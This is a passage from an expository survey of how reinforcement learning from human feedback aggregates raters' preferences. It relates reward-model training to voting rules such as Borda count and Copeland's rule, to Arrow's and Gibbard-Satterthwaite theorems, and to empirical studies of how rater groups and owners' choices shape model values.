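The researchers then fine-tuned seven models with DPO on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white raters' feedback scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'.

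This is direct evidence that changing the raters changes the model, though not by much. The effect may be small partly because people within each group disagreed a lot. Agreement on toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison is also imperfect because each reply had only about three raters, so two groups could not have judged exactly the same replies.

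It is also unclear what "more emotionally aware" means, because GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models. Its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but conservatives and liberals had already applied the term differently. A model trained on conservatives' ratings might do better if conservatives scored it.

How the researchers handled disagreement made a larger difference than which group they asked. Training on every individual toxicity rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no fine-tuning, while training on majority verdicts lowered it by only 0.158. Having more data doesn't fully explain the gap, because averaging the ratings also leaves one label per reply, yet it lowered toxicity by 0.229. A model's owner makes this kind of choice after the raters have finished their work.

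The owner's choice of example answers can matter even more. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through training. They asked the models open questions on 11 contested topics and used GPT-4o to classify each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed. They first fine-tuned the models on example answers from one of two popular datasets. WildChat, a set of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, raised one Llama model's probability of giving a neutral reply about immigration by 0.38. Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive reply by 0.15. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views. Yet a model trained on WildChat also picks up the caution of another company's model.

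Further training on two standard sets of preference comparisons changed the models' views much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, a description that fits abortion better than climate change, where support rose by 0.20 with PPO, a standard algorithm for training against a reward model. They suggest that this stage usually has little effect because the preferred and rejected replies in these datasets differ mostly in style and seldom in stance. To test this, they generated pairs of replies that took opposite sides, then trained models once with the supportive replies marked as preferred and once with the labels reversed. With the supportive replies preferred, DPO raised one Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53, while PPO, with its normal penalty for moving away from the starting model, left it unchanged. With the labels reversed, DPO moved the model only partway towards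 opposition, and PPO again changed little. The same comparisons can therefore produce very different views depending on the training method the owner chooses.

### Reading values off reward models

A reward model is easier to examine than a chatbot because researchers can get a score for any answer, whereas a chatbot may refuse to respond. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score every answer to hundreds of OpinionQA questions, then converted the scores into probabilities. The results best matched the views of people from the American South with less formal education. These are almost the opposite of the groups that Santurkar and colleagues found closest to OpenAI's feedback-trained models.

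That doesn't overturn the earlier result, since Elle tested different models at a different stage of training. The models largely matched the same groups best, but three of the seven come from a single project, OpenAssistant. Converting scores to probabilities may also contribute to this overlap. If a reward model scores four answers within a tenth of a point of each other, their probabilities are nearly equal, and the alignment measure favours groups whose opinions are evenly spread. Even without that complication, the audit couldn't show whether a leaning came from raters or from pretraining, because a reward model starts out as a language model.

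In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama did so for words about individual achievement and freedom. The pattern appeared even in a pair that one developer had trained on the same comparisons, so differences in the comparisons can't explain it.

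The researchers then trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama, using the same comparisons and settings for both. After about 77,000 comparisons the gap had narrowed but not closed, and it took roughly 100,000 to offset it. Since both reward models learned from the same raters' choices, the remaining difference must come from the models they started as. This shows that a reward model's scores don't reflect only what its raters wanted, although one-word answers are weak evidence about the advice a full assistant would give. A later section discusses how long the starting model's influence lasts.

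None of these experiments isolates the effect of the owner's written instructions. To do that, researchers would need comparable raters to judge the same outputs under two different sets of guidelines, then train the same base model on each set of judgements. OpenAI changed its guidelines between InstructGPT's training and its final evaluation but did not train a second model under the later guidelines. Outsiders could run the experiment on small open models, as Ali, Bhatia and Christian and their colleagues did for the other causes. For the chatbots most people use, only the owners have the necessary rater records, guidelines and base models.

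## What voting rule does reward training apply?

Under ideal conditions, a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to raters' conflicting choices ranks outputs exactly as Borda count would. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed that rule for elections in the eighteenth century. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the result for RLHF.

An output's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The points in the 23-rater election are the same score on a different scale. C's 25 points, out of a possible 46, equal a Borda score of 0.54.

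### Why fitted scores follow Borda count

Under ideal conditions, raters compare every pair of outputs equally often, there are enough comparisons to reveal the true split on each pair, and the reward model can give each output any score, regardless of the scores it gives the others. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof.

Take an output y and an alternative z. Nudging up the score of y changes the training loss on this pair at a rate equal to the predicted share of raters who prefer y minus the actual share. At the best fit no nudge can lower the total loss, so over all the alternatives these differences must cancel:

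$$\sum_{z} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}} \;=\; \sum_{z} P(y \succ z)$$

Dividing both sides by the number of alternatives makes the right-hand side y's Borda score. So a fitted model matches each output's average win rate, even though it can be wrong about particular pairs.

Counting a comparison of y with itself as a tie adds one half to both sides. The left-hand sum then runs over the same outputs for every y, so it depends on y only through r(y), and it grows as r(y) grows. One output therefore has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score.

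The equation is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues find it in a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results, and in later work by Bradley and Terry, Ford, Daniels and Jech. All of them assumed that the choices follow a Bradley-Terry model. The modern version, which Halpern and colleagues credit to Anderson and colleagues (2009), drops that assumption, so it covers raters who want different things.

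The result also holds for the ideal trained policy, whether or not training uses a separate reward model. Outputs with higher Borda scores get larger increases in probability over the base model.

### A majority favourite that loses

Suppose 60% of raters rank three outputs A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
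| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A wins 60% of the votes against B and 60% against C, so it is the Condorcet winner, and most raters also put it first. Its Borda score, the average of those two shares, is 0.6. B scores 0.7, the average of 0.4 and 1, and C scores 0.2, the average of 0.4 and 0. The best-fitting rewards are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, so training favours B. The fitted model understates A's share against B, wrongly predicting that A loses, and overstates A's share against C by the same amount, so A's average stays at 60%.

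*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same preferences in an example about favourite colours, where three of five people rank blue first but Borda count picks red.

If we remove C, A beats B 60–40, even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B. B had led only because every rater preferred it to C, while 40% preferred C to A.

This can happen even if the model still sometimes writes C. Raters often compare drafts from the current model, so an alternative counts towards the Borda average in proportion to how often the model writes it. Here B scores highest if C makes up more than a fifth of the drafts, and A scores highest if it makes up less.

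Choosing which outputs to compare is therefore a source of power, held mostly by the owner. An owner could cross the one-fifth threshold by drawing drafts from an older model that writes C more often, or by filtering out weak drafts before anyone sees them. It wouldn't have to discard or reweight any judgements, and raters who see two drafts at a time couldn't notice. A rule that always picks the Condorcet winner would choose A with or without C. However, Arrow's theorem, covered in the next section, limits how far any rule can avoid depending on which outputs are compared.

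The owner can also change the result without hiring new raters, by collecting more comparisons under one criterion than another. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the criterion they applied. In one of Anthropic's public datasets, raters judged some comparisons on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. A reward model fitted to both sets doesn't receive the criterion as input, so the Borda average covers criteria as well as people, and the criterion with more comparisons gets more weight.

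Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of possible scores for each output instead of one number. On the Anthropic data, this showed where the two criteria conflicted. Penalising outputs with a wide range also made the reward model much less likely to prefer responses that comply with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

### When paraphrases shift the result

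The mix of outputs can also change by accident, because language models tend to write the same answer in several ways. If three paraphrases of B are added to the example, and raters split evenly between any two versions of B, A still beats every other output 60–40 and keeps its Borda score of 0.6. B now has five opponents and scores 0.4 against A, 1 against C and 0.5 against each paraphrase, for an average of 0.58. A comes first again because the comparisons with C, which had put B ahead, now make up a smaller part of B's average.

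Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose that training should be robust to approximate clones, meaning that adding an output very close to an existing one should barely change any of the rewards. They prove that standard Bradley-Terry training lacks this property, and they fix it by giving less weight to outputs that have many similar ones.

To set the weights, the method represents each output as a point in a space where similar outputs lie close together. An output's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other output in the comparison set. In an illustration of the method, the space is a square, and the outputs at three of its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate beside one of the outputs weighted 0.375 cuts that output's weight to 0.025 and gives the near-duplicate 0.395. The other two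 outputs lose only 0.035 and 0.01. The training loss on each pair is then weighted in proportion to the product of the two outputs' weights, so the fitted rewards follow a weighted Borda score. In the example with paraphrases, if A and C each have a third of the weight and the four versions of B share the remaining third, B comes first however many paraphrases the model writes.

This fix works only as well as its measure of similarity. The weights depend on the embedding, the method that turns text into points, and on what the owner counts as the space of possible outputs. If the chosen space gives C less than a fifth of the weight, A wins. An embedding might also place "take this with alcohol" close to "don't take this with alcohol", although raters would strongly object to treating them as duplicates. The proof rules out such cases by assuming that raters value nearby outputs almost equally.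 The fix stops the winner from depending on which outputs happened to be sampled, but the owner still chooses the embedding and the output space, and few outsiders could check that choice.

Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, adding near-duplicates to the data changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. With the weights, the average rewards stayed roughly the same. This shows that the problem can occur with real text and a neural network, but the researchers built the imbalance into the data and draw no conclusion about how common it is in practice.

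### Taking a majority vote first

Some owners collect several judgements on each pair and take a majority vote before fitting the reward model. This changes the voting rule, because a 60–40 split enters the training data as a simple win. According to Halpern and colleagues, the majority vote is a deliberate choice in many prominent systems, where the minority's judgements are treated as noise.

The Borda theorem explains why. After the vote, the recorded share for each pair is either 1 or 0. The fitted rewards still rank outputs by their average share, which is now the proportion of majority contests each output wins. Ranking options by the number of majority contests they win is Copeland's rule. In the example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first. A stays first when the owner adds outputs to the comparison set, unless a majority prefers one of them to A.

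The drawback is that the size of each majority no longer matters. A 51–49 split has the same effect as a 99–1 split, and a minority that loses every vote does not show up in the data. Copeland's rule can also produce ties. In the 23-rater election, A, B and C each win one contest, so all three would get the same reward, while Borda count put C narrowly ahead.

### When every rater agrees

If every rater prefers one output to another, a sensible rule should rank the preferred output higher. Economists call this requirement Pareto optimality, and Borda count meets it. Any rater who prefers the worse output to a third output must also prefer the better output to that third one, so the better output can't have a lower average score.

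The Borda theorem assumes that each output's score can be set independently, but a real reward model computes every score from one shared set of parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which each output has a fixed list of numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. An owner gets such a model by freezing a language model and training only a new last layer.

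They proved that, for the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of similar losses, there are sets of outputs and raters for which the best-fitting weights put two outputs in the wrong order even though every rater agrees on the right one. This can happen even if the owner knows every rater's complete ranking and a weighted sum could fit each ranking on its own. The theorem doesn't establish how common such cases are.

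A version of their construction with invented features shows how it happens. Six outputs differ in detail and warmth. For 60% of raters, an output's value is its detail plus four times its warmth. The other 40% want less detail and don't care about warmth.

| Output | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 1.00 | 7.0 | −3.0 | 0.75 |
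| P′ | 2.9 | 1.00 | 6.9 | −2.9 | 0.73 |
| Q | 2.0 | 1.00 | 6.0 | −2.0 | 0.53 |
| Q′ | 1.9 | 1.00 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| R | 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.22 |
| R′ | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.1 | −0.9 | 0.20 |

Everyone prefers R′ to R. The larger group prefers it because it is slightly warmer, and the smaller group because it is slightly less detailed. But the best-fitting weights, about 0.22 for detail and 0.09 for warmth, rank R above R′.

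Twelve of the fifteen possible comparisons are between outputs that differ a lot in detail, and in each, 60% of raters choose the more detailed output. A modest positive weight on detail predicts all twelve fairly well. R′ would score above R only if warmth had more than twice the weight of detail, which would make the other predictions worse. R and R′ are so similar that ordering them correctly reduces the loss very little, so the weights that minimise the loss put them in the wrong order.

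Taking a majority vote first solves only part of the problem. Ge and colleagues show that it recovers the majority's ranking whenever some set of weights can produce that ranking. However, they prove that with weighted sums, any rule that uses only the direction of each majority will sometimes violate unanimity. Such a rule treats a 51% majority and a unanimous one alike, so when no weights can satisfy every majority, it may override the unanimous one.

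The proposed repair adapts Copeland's rule. It considers only weights that rank one output above another whenever all raters do. Among the outputs that such weights can put first, it chooses the one that beats the most other outputs in pairwise majority votes, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. A computer can check each step quickly. The resulting ranking matches the majority's ranking whenever weights can produce it, and puts an output first if most raters do. If a rater moves the winning output up in their ranking, it still wins.

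In the example, this procedure returns the ranking of the 60%. That ranking matches the preferences of the other 40% only on R′ and R, where everyone agreed. The procedure also requires knowing which preferences are unanimous, which an owner can't know if it collects only one judgement per pair. Ge and colleagues present their work as a framework for comparing rules and don't claim that it outperforms existing training.

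Their guarantee also assumes that a weighted sum can represent each rater's ranking, which may be false. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give an example with three outputs whose values on a single feature are 0, 1 and 2. A weighted sum can rank them in ascending or descending order, but can't produce the other four rankings.

Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a separate correction to each output's weighted sum, and look for the smallest total correction that makes the rewards satisfy all the unanimous and majority preferences. If the majority preferences form a cycle, they drop enough of them to break it, but never drop a unanimous preference. The corrected rewards satisfy unanimity and rank any Condorcet winner first, whatever the raters' preferences are. The total correction measures how far those preferences are from anything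 the features can express.

But these corrections exist only for outputs in the training data. A new output gets only the weighted sum, which can still violate the raters' preferences. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the weighted sum for each comparison it gets wrong. On a real dataset with individual raters' judgements, this version violated 16.12% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than standard Bradley-Terry training of the same simple model. The improvement was modest, and many violations remained.

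It is unclear how much of this applies to the largest reward models, whose owners usually train the features too. Nasipuri and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) showed that the failures also occur with polynomial formulas, which are more flexible than weighted sums. Hollender and Kraiczy also found that unanimity holds if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly, though majority preferences can still lose. Most comparisons in the example above involve a large difference in detail, so their coverage is far from even. Varied comparisons may protect unanimity in practice, but neither Ge and colleagues nor Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often a full-sized reward model gets a unanimous pair wrong.

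### The case for Borda count

Choosing B over A in the three-output example may be reasonable, because 40% of raters rank A last and none rank B last. If A is a joke that most people enjoy but a large minority find insulting, an assistant with millions of users should arguably tell B instead. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring answers that a broad range of people find acceptable over answers backed by a narrower majority.

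The usual objection is that this rewards blandness, because an answer that everyone finds fairly good can beat one that many people love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may partly explain why some models feel like "the safe average", along with deliberate safety training. The theory does predict blandness, but cautious guidelines and a narrow range of drafts would also produce it. To separate these causes, an owner would have to train models on the same comparisons under different voting rules.

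A stronger objection is that Borda count measures an output's acceptability only relative to the other outputs in the comparison set. The 40% show how little they like A by ranking it below C. Without C, their choices would show only that they prefer B to A, not how much the difference matters to them.

Copeland's rule does no better when a minority has much more at stake than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather read about something other than Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Both rules would teach the chatbot to mention the grants less. Most users would benefit slightly, but some might never learn how they could afford college. A later section considers rules meant to limit such losses of welfare.

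### Does standard training respect majorities after all?

Standard training can pass over the majority's favourite, yet it works well in practice. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to owners usually paying for only one judgement per comparison. The paper assumes that exactly one rater judges each pair of outputs, possibly a different rater for each pair, and that the reward model is fully flexible. It proves that, under these conditions, standard training ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one, and reproduces the majority's full ranking if there is one. With a single judgement, the recorded share for each pair is 1 or 0, as it would be after a majority vote, so Borda count and Copeland's rule give the same ranking.

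The assumption about judgements is realistic for some projects, such as InstructGPT, where a single rater ranked all the outputs for most prompts and so judged every pair. It doesn't hold for datasets such as Community Alignment, where many prompts had several raters.

The more serious problem is that a "majority" in this theorem may be a single person. Suppose that, in the 60–40 example, one randomly drawn rater judges each of the three pairs. A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). B always beats C, so it wins both of its comparisons whenever it beats A, which happens 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the three judgements form a cycle and all three outputs get the same reward. The theorem holds in every case, yet B comes first more often than A, even though 60% of raters prefer A. Averaged over all possible draws, A wins 1.2 comparisons, B 1.4 and C 0.4,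 which is twice their Borda scores.

A does better if one rater ranks all three outputs, as in the InstructGPT project, because it then comes first 60% of the time. But that holds only for one prompt in isolation. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 versions of the same question, and a different rater ranks the three kinds of answer each time. A reward model that treats the versions alike has to fit a single set of scores to 600 rankings of one kind and 400 of the other, as in the original example, so it puts B first. To avoid Borda count, the model would have to memorise individual judgements, and it would then score new outputs poorly.

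The guarantee is also less useful when majorities form cycles. Xiao and colleagues cite a result by Liu and colleagues that, even with three raters, a cycle somewhere among the outputs becomes almost certain as the number of outputs grows. A cycle rules out a full majority ranking, though a Condorcet winner may still exist outside the cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the same work as showing that cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows. That can't be true of every population, since in the 60–40 example more raters make a cycle less likely.

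Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of hiring raters. They recommend that owners that collect several judgements per pair take the majority vote before fitting. An owner that follows this advice would be choosing Copeland's rule on purpose, and would need enough judgements on each pair for the recorded majority to match the real one.

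## Do the impossibility theorems of voting apply, and can raters game the result?

Borda count lets opinions about a third output decide between two others, and majority votes can go round in a circle. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no cleverer rule avoids every fault of this kind. His theorem covers any rule that takes each rater's ranking of three or more outputs and returns one collective ranking. No such rule can meet all five of these conditions, though it is easy to meet any four:

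| Condition | Requirement | A rule that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings raters submit | Majority comparison, limited to cases where cycles can't arise |
| Transitivity | If A ranks above B and B above C, A ranks above C | Majority comparison on every pair |
| Unanimity | If every rater prefers A to B, A ranks above B | A fixed order that the owner wrote in advance |
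| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of A and B depends only on how each rater orders A and B | Borda count |
| No dictator | No single rater's preferences always prevail | Copying one rater's ranking |

The 60–40 example shows how Borda count breaks independence. When 60% of raters rank the outputs A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, B comes first with a score of 0.7 to A's 0.6. If the 40% then move C below A, their ranking becomes B, A, C. A's score rises to 0.8 and A takes first place, although no rater has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. An ideal reward model ranks outputs as Borda count does, so independence is the condition that standard training fails to meet.

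### Does Arrow's theorem rule out democratic alignment?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concluded from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule lets an owner train a model democratically, meaning with all raters treated alike. Mishra also concluded, from a related theorem by Amartya Sen, that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible".

The conclusion from Arrow is too strong. Borda count, Copeland's rule and instant runoff all treat raters alike. Each breaks Arrow's independence condition, but so do ordinary elections whenever a minor candidate splits the vote, and few people would call those elections undemocratic for that reason. The theorem also requires a rule to meet Arrow's conditions on every possible set of rankings, so a rule that fails on some of them may still work well on the rankings that raters actually have.

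Reasonable voting rules can still disagree, as they did in the 23-rater election. Mishra recommends that owners disclose their voting rule in the model card, the fact sheet that developers publish with a model. This is good advice even without an impossibility theorem.

Sen's theorem is about private matters, such as the colour of your own walls, on which your preference should prevail whatever the majority thinks. Sen proved that no rule can give even two people a protected choice of this kind and also respect every unanimous preference, if it has to work for all possible rankings. Mishra applies this to a model that must say whether a political party is fascist. The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "it's complicated". Suppose Ana ranks them complicated, yes, no, and Ben ranks them yes, no, complicated. If Ana may decide between "complicated" and "yes", she rules out "yes". If Ben may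 decide between "no" and "complicated", he rules out "complicated". That leaves "no", yet both of them prefer "yes" to "no". (Mishra gives the second rater the ranking no, complicated, yes. With that ranking there is no conflict, because "no" respects both people's choices and no other answer is unanimously better.)

Sen's theorem is sound but fits this case poorly, because what a model tells the public about a party isn't a private matter for Ana or for Ben. Where a matter is private, such as how bluntly an assistant talks to one user, the model can treat each user differently. The conflict returns only if people also care about what others see, for instance if Ana minds more about what Ben reads than about what she reads herself. Mishra's other recommendation, to align models narrowly with particular groups of users, would in effect treat people differently. The theorem therefore gives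 a reason not to impose one behaviour on everyone in private matters, but it doesn't show that feedback training can't work.

### Which condition to give up

One way round Arrow's theorem is to collect more than rankings. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, point to the established options of giving each output a numerical value for each person or asking people for probabilities instead of a single choice. If an owner averages raters' scores, the result has no cycles and no dictator, and it respects unanimity. The order of A and B depends only on their scores. However, averaging violates independence in Arrow's strict sense, which allows the rule to use each rater's order of A and B but not the size of the gap between their scores.

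Comparisons can reveal how much more a rater values one output than another, but only under favourable conditions. In the Bradley-Terry model, this gap shows only in how often the rater picks A over B, so the owner needs repeated judgements or a model that pools each rater's choices over many pairs. Even then, comparisons mix up how strongly a rater prefers an output with how reliably they pick the one they value more. A careful rater will seem to care more than a hasty one who would benefit equally.

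Another option is to let the policy randomise, which means giving up a collective ranking and, with it, transitivity. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) study a maximal lottery (explained in the next section), a policy that no other policy beats on average in majority comparisons. They prove that, if no majority comparison ties, this policy mixes several outputs exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. Randomising therefore deals with cycles, but it doesn't generally protect minorities, since the policy always answers A if A beats every other output by 51 to 49.

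Arrow's theorem also no longer applies if preferences have enough structure, because it assumes that raters could rank the answers in any order (unrestricted domain). Suppose three raters want answers of about 100, 200 and 500 words, and each prefers lengths closer to their own ideal. Majority preferences then can't form a cycle, and the middle rater's 200 words beats any other length. This is no longer guaranteed if raters also care about a second quality, such as tone. Whether real preferences are structured enough is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by topic.

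Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, object that the comparison with elections is loose. In an election, a fixed set of voters ranks a fixed list of candidates to find a winner. In RLHF, a sample of raters each compare a few of the unlimited possible outputs, and the owner needs a score for any output to any prompt that also suits people who were never asked. Dai and Fleisig restate the voting conditions to match. Their version of unanimity requires that if everyone in the population would prefer one output to another by more than some margin, the scores must also differ by more than that margin, even for outputs that no rater has seen. They set aside the condition that a majority's first choice must win, because a reward model scores outputs and doesn't pick a winner.

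An owner that wants to generalise from a sample of judgements has a good reason to give up independence, because a reward model can score a new output only by extrapolating from judgements of other outputs. If opinions about C could never affect how A compares with B, the model couldn't rank an A that raters hadn't seen. But Arrow's theorem still applies to the outputs that raters did see, since the reward model ranks those as well.

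Restating a condition can also change what it guarantees. Dai and Fleisig's version of the Condorcet condition uses the average gap in value across the population, which they describe as capturing majority preference. But this average also depends on how strongly people prefer each option. If 60 people prefer A by one point and 40 prefer B by three, B is ahead by 0.6 points on average, even though most people prefer A. Still, Dai and Fleisig are right that it is naive to read Arrow's theorem as proof that direct public input is untenable, because which conditions matter depends on the decision.

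### How often majorities form cycles

Cycles matter because they mark the limit of what a single score can represent. Liu and colleagues prove that, barring ties, a reward model can match every majority preference if and only if there are no cycles. With three outputs, cycles are uncommon: in a simulation, about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings produced one. With n outputs and at least three raters, the chance of a cycle somewhere is at least

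$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it approaches certainty quickly as outputs are added. A Condorcet winner also becomes rare. With three raters, its probability falls roughly as 1/√n, so a hundred times as many outputs makes a winner about ten times less likely.

These results depend on Liu and colleagues' assumption that each rater draws a complete ranking of the outputs independently of the others. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely. In the more general version, called the Luce model, each output has a weight, and the rater picks an output for first place with probability proportional to its weight. The rater then picks second place from the remaining outputs in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay within fixed bounds, so no output can be overwhelmingly favoured over the rest.

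The Luce model undercuts the pessimistic reading of the theorem. If A has weight 3 and B has weight 1, then 75% of the population prefers A to B, as a Bradley-Terry model predicts when the scores are the logarithms of the weights. If the weights differ, such a population has no cycles, and a standard reward model can represent it perfectly. The cycles come from asking only a few people. Three raters often won't reproduce a 75–25 split, and with enough outputs, some of their majorities will form a cycle by chance. When all rankings are equally likely, every pair is tied in the wider population, so the cycles again come from sampling.

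Liu and colleagues' theorem is evidence that the majority preferences of a small panel are a poor guide to those of the population. It is weaker evidence for their own conclusion, that rewards cannot fully align models with human preferences. The unreliability of small panels is still a problem for owners, who rarely have more than a few judgements on each pair of responses.

Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study as evidence that cycles occur in real data, but it long predates chatbots trained on preferences. Raters' judgements of model outputs may produce fewer cycles than the paper's assumptions imply, because raters share many standards, such as disliking a garbled summary. The prompts in Community Alignment that several people judged could support a first estimate of how often cycles occur.

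### When raters misreport

The discussion so far has assumed that raters answer honestly. A rule is strategyproof if a rater can never do better by lying, whatever the other raters do. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a rule picks one winner from people's rankings and at least three options can win, it is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship. Randomising helps little, because Gibbard also showed that a strategyproof random rule must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed options.

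Borda count is easy to manipulate. In the 60–40 example, if just over a third of A's supporters keep A first but falsely rank B last, B's score falls below 0.6 and A wins.

Raters can shift an average score by exaggerating. Suppose five raters report how many points better they find A than B, and their honest answers are −2, −1, −1, 0.5 and 1. The average is −0.5, so B wins. If the last rater reports 10 instead of 1, the average rises to 1.3 and A wins. She can't raise the median, which stays at −1, because her honest answer is already above it. Raters who only choose between outputs can exaggerate too. Someone who would honestly pick A 73% of the time can pick it every time, which makes the fitted gap between A and B much larger.

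In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters whose values are weighted sums of an output's features. In one example, two raters each care about a single, different feature, such as detail for the first and warmth for the second. Output A has 0.5 units of each feature, while output B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. The owner maximises total reported value, so if both raters are honest, the owner chooses A, which is worth 0.5 to each. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, A's reported total drops from 1 to 0.5 and B wins with 0.75. She gains 0.25 and the second rater loses 0.5. In a more extreme case, one strategic rater can make a method of this kind almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

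Fully preventing raters from gaming the result can greatly reduce the group's welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. For a team of 40, that is 2.5%. Suppose one rater, the dictator, decides for the team. The dictator values A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other 39 raters value A at 0 and B at 1. The dictator chooses A, which gives the group a total of 1, when B would have given it almost 40. Real teams will seldom disagree in this way, so the bound is a poor guide to the typical loss.

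Their alternative is to tolerate a small incentive to lie. The method estimates each rater's feature weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. With d features and n comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), provided that the rater's comparisons cover the full range of things the model might do. The loss of average welfare is at most about

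$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy. Hiring more raters shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. If an owner doubles the team, each rater has to judge four times as many pairs to keep the second term steady, which means eight times as many judgements in total.

The guarantee also assumes that the model can combine the features in any proportions, so that raters vote separately on how much of each feature they want. In the two-rater example, detail and warmth could not be varied separately, which is why a rater could gain by lying about warmth. Features of real writing are often linked in this way. For example, a more detailed answer is usually longer.

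Kleine Buening and colleagues state that their method approaches the best policy as the number of raters and comparisons grows. This holds only if the median rater resembles the average one. If 70% of raters give warmth a weight of −1 and 30% give it +5, the average is +0.8, so warmer answers would raise average welfare. But the median stays at −1 however many raters the owner hires. Because the median ignores how strongly raters feel, it stops them from exaggerating, but it also ignores a minority that sincerely has more at stake.

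Park and colleagues consider raters who report probabilities, and propose charging them for their influence. Their example uses a rule that takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer, then rescales the results to add up to one. One rater believes the model should give answer A 60% of the time, and all the others believe 20%. If everyone reports honestly, the result is 33%. If the first rater instead claims 87% (exactly 13/15), the result is the 60% she wanted.

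Under Park and colleagues' payment scheme, the owner picks the result with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports, then charges each rater for the extra distance that her report imposes on the others. Suppose three raters want A to appear 20%, 20% and 60% of the time, and distance is measured by squared difference, so that the result is the average of the reports. If the third rater is honest, the result is 33%, its distance from her true preference is 0.071 and her charge is 0.036. If she claims 100%, the result is 47%. The distance falls to 0.018, but her charge rises to 0.142, so she is worse off overall. Park and colleagues prove that under such charges, reporting honestly is a rater's best strategy whatever the others report.

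The scheme avoids the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem by adding money, and it works only if raters trade money against influence at a known rate. Charging contractors would also be odd, since they expect the owner to pay them. Park and colleagues suggest that a regulator could impose the charges as a tax, or a company could adjust raters' pay. Their experiments test reward models for different raters and ways of combining scores, but not the charges.

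It is unclear how often raters manipulate feedback in practice. Kleine Buening and colleagues imagine raters promoting narratives they favour, and Park and colleagues mention people who give extreme scores on rating sites, but neither paper documents an attempt to manipulate a language model. Neither paper examines public leaderboards, which rank chatbots by visitors' votes. Leaderboards look like easier targets than hired panels, because outsiders can vote and companies benefit from a high rank. Manipulation would also be hard to detect, even by showing raters the same items twice, because a rater who lies consistently produces the same data as an honest rater with unusual views.

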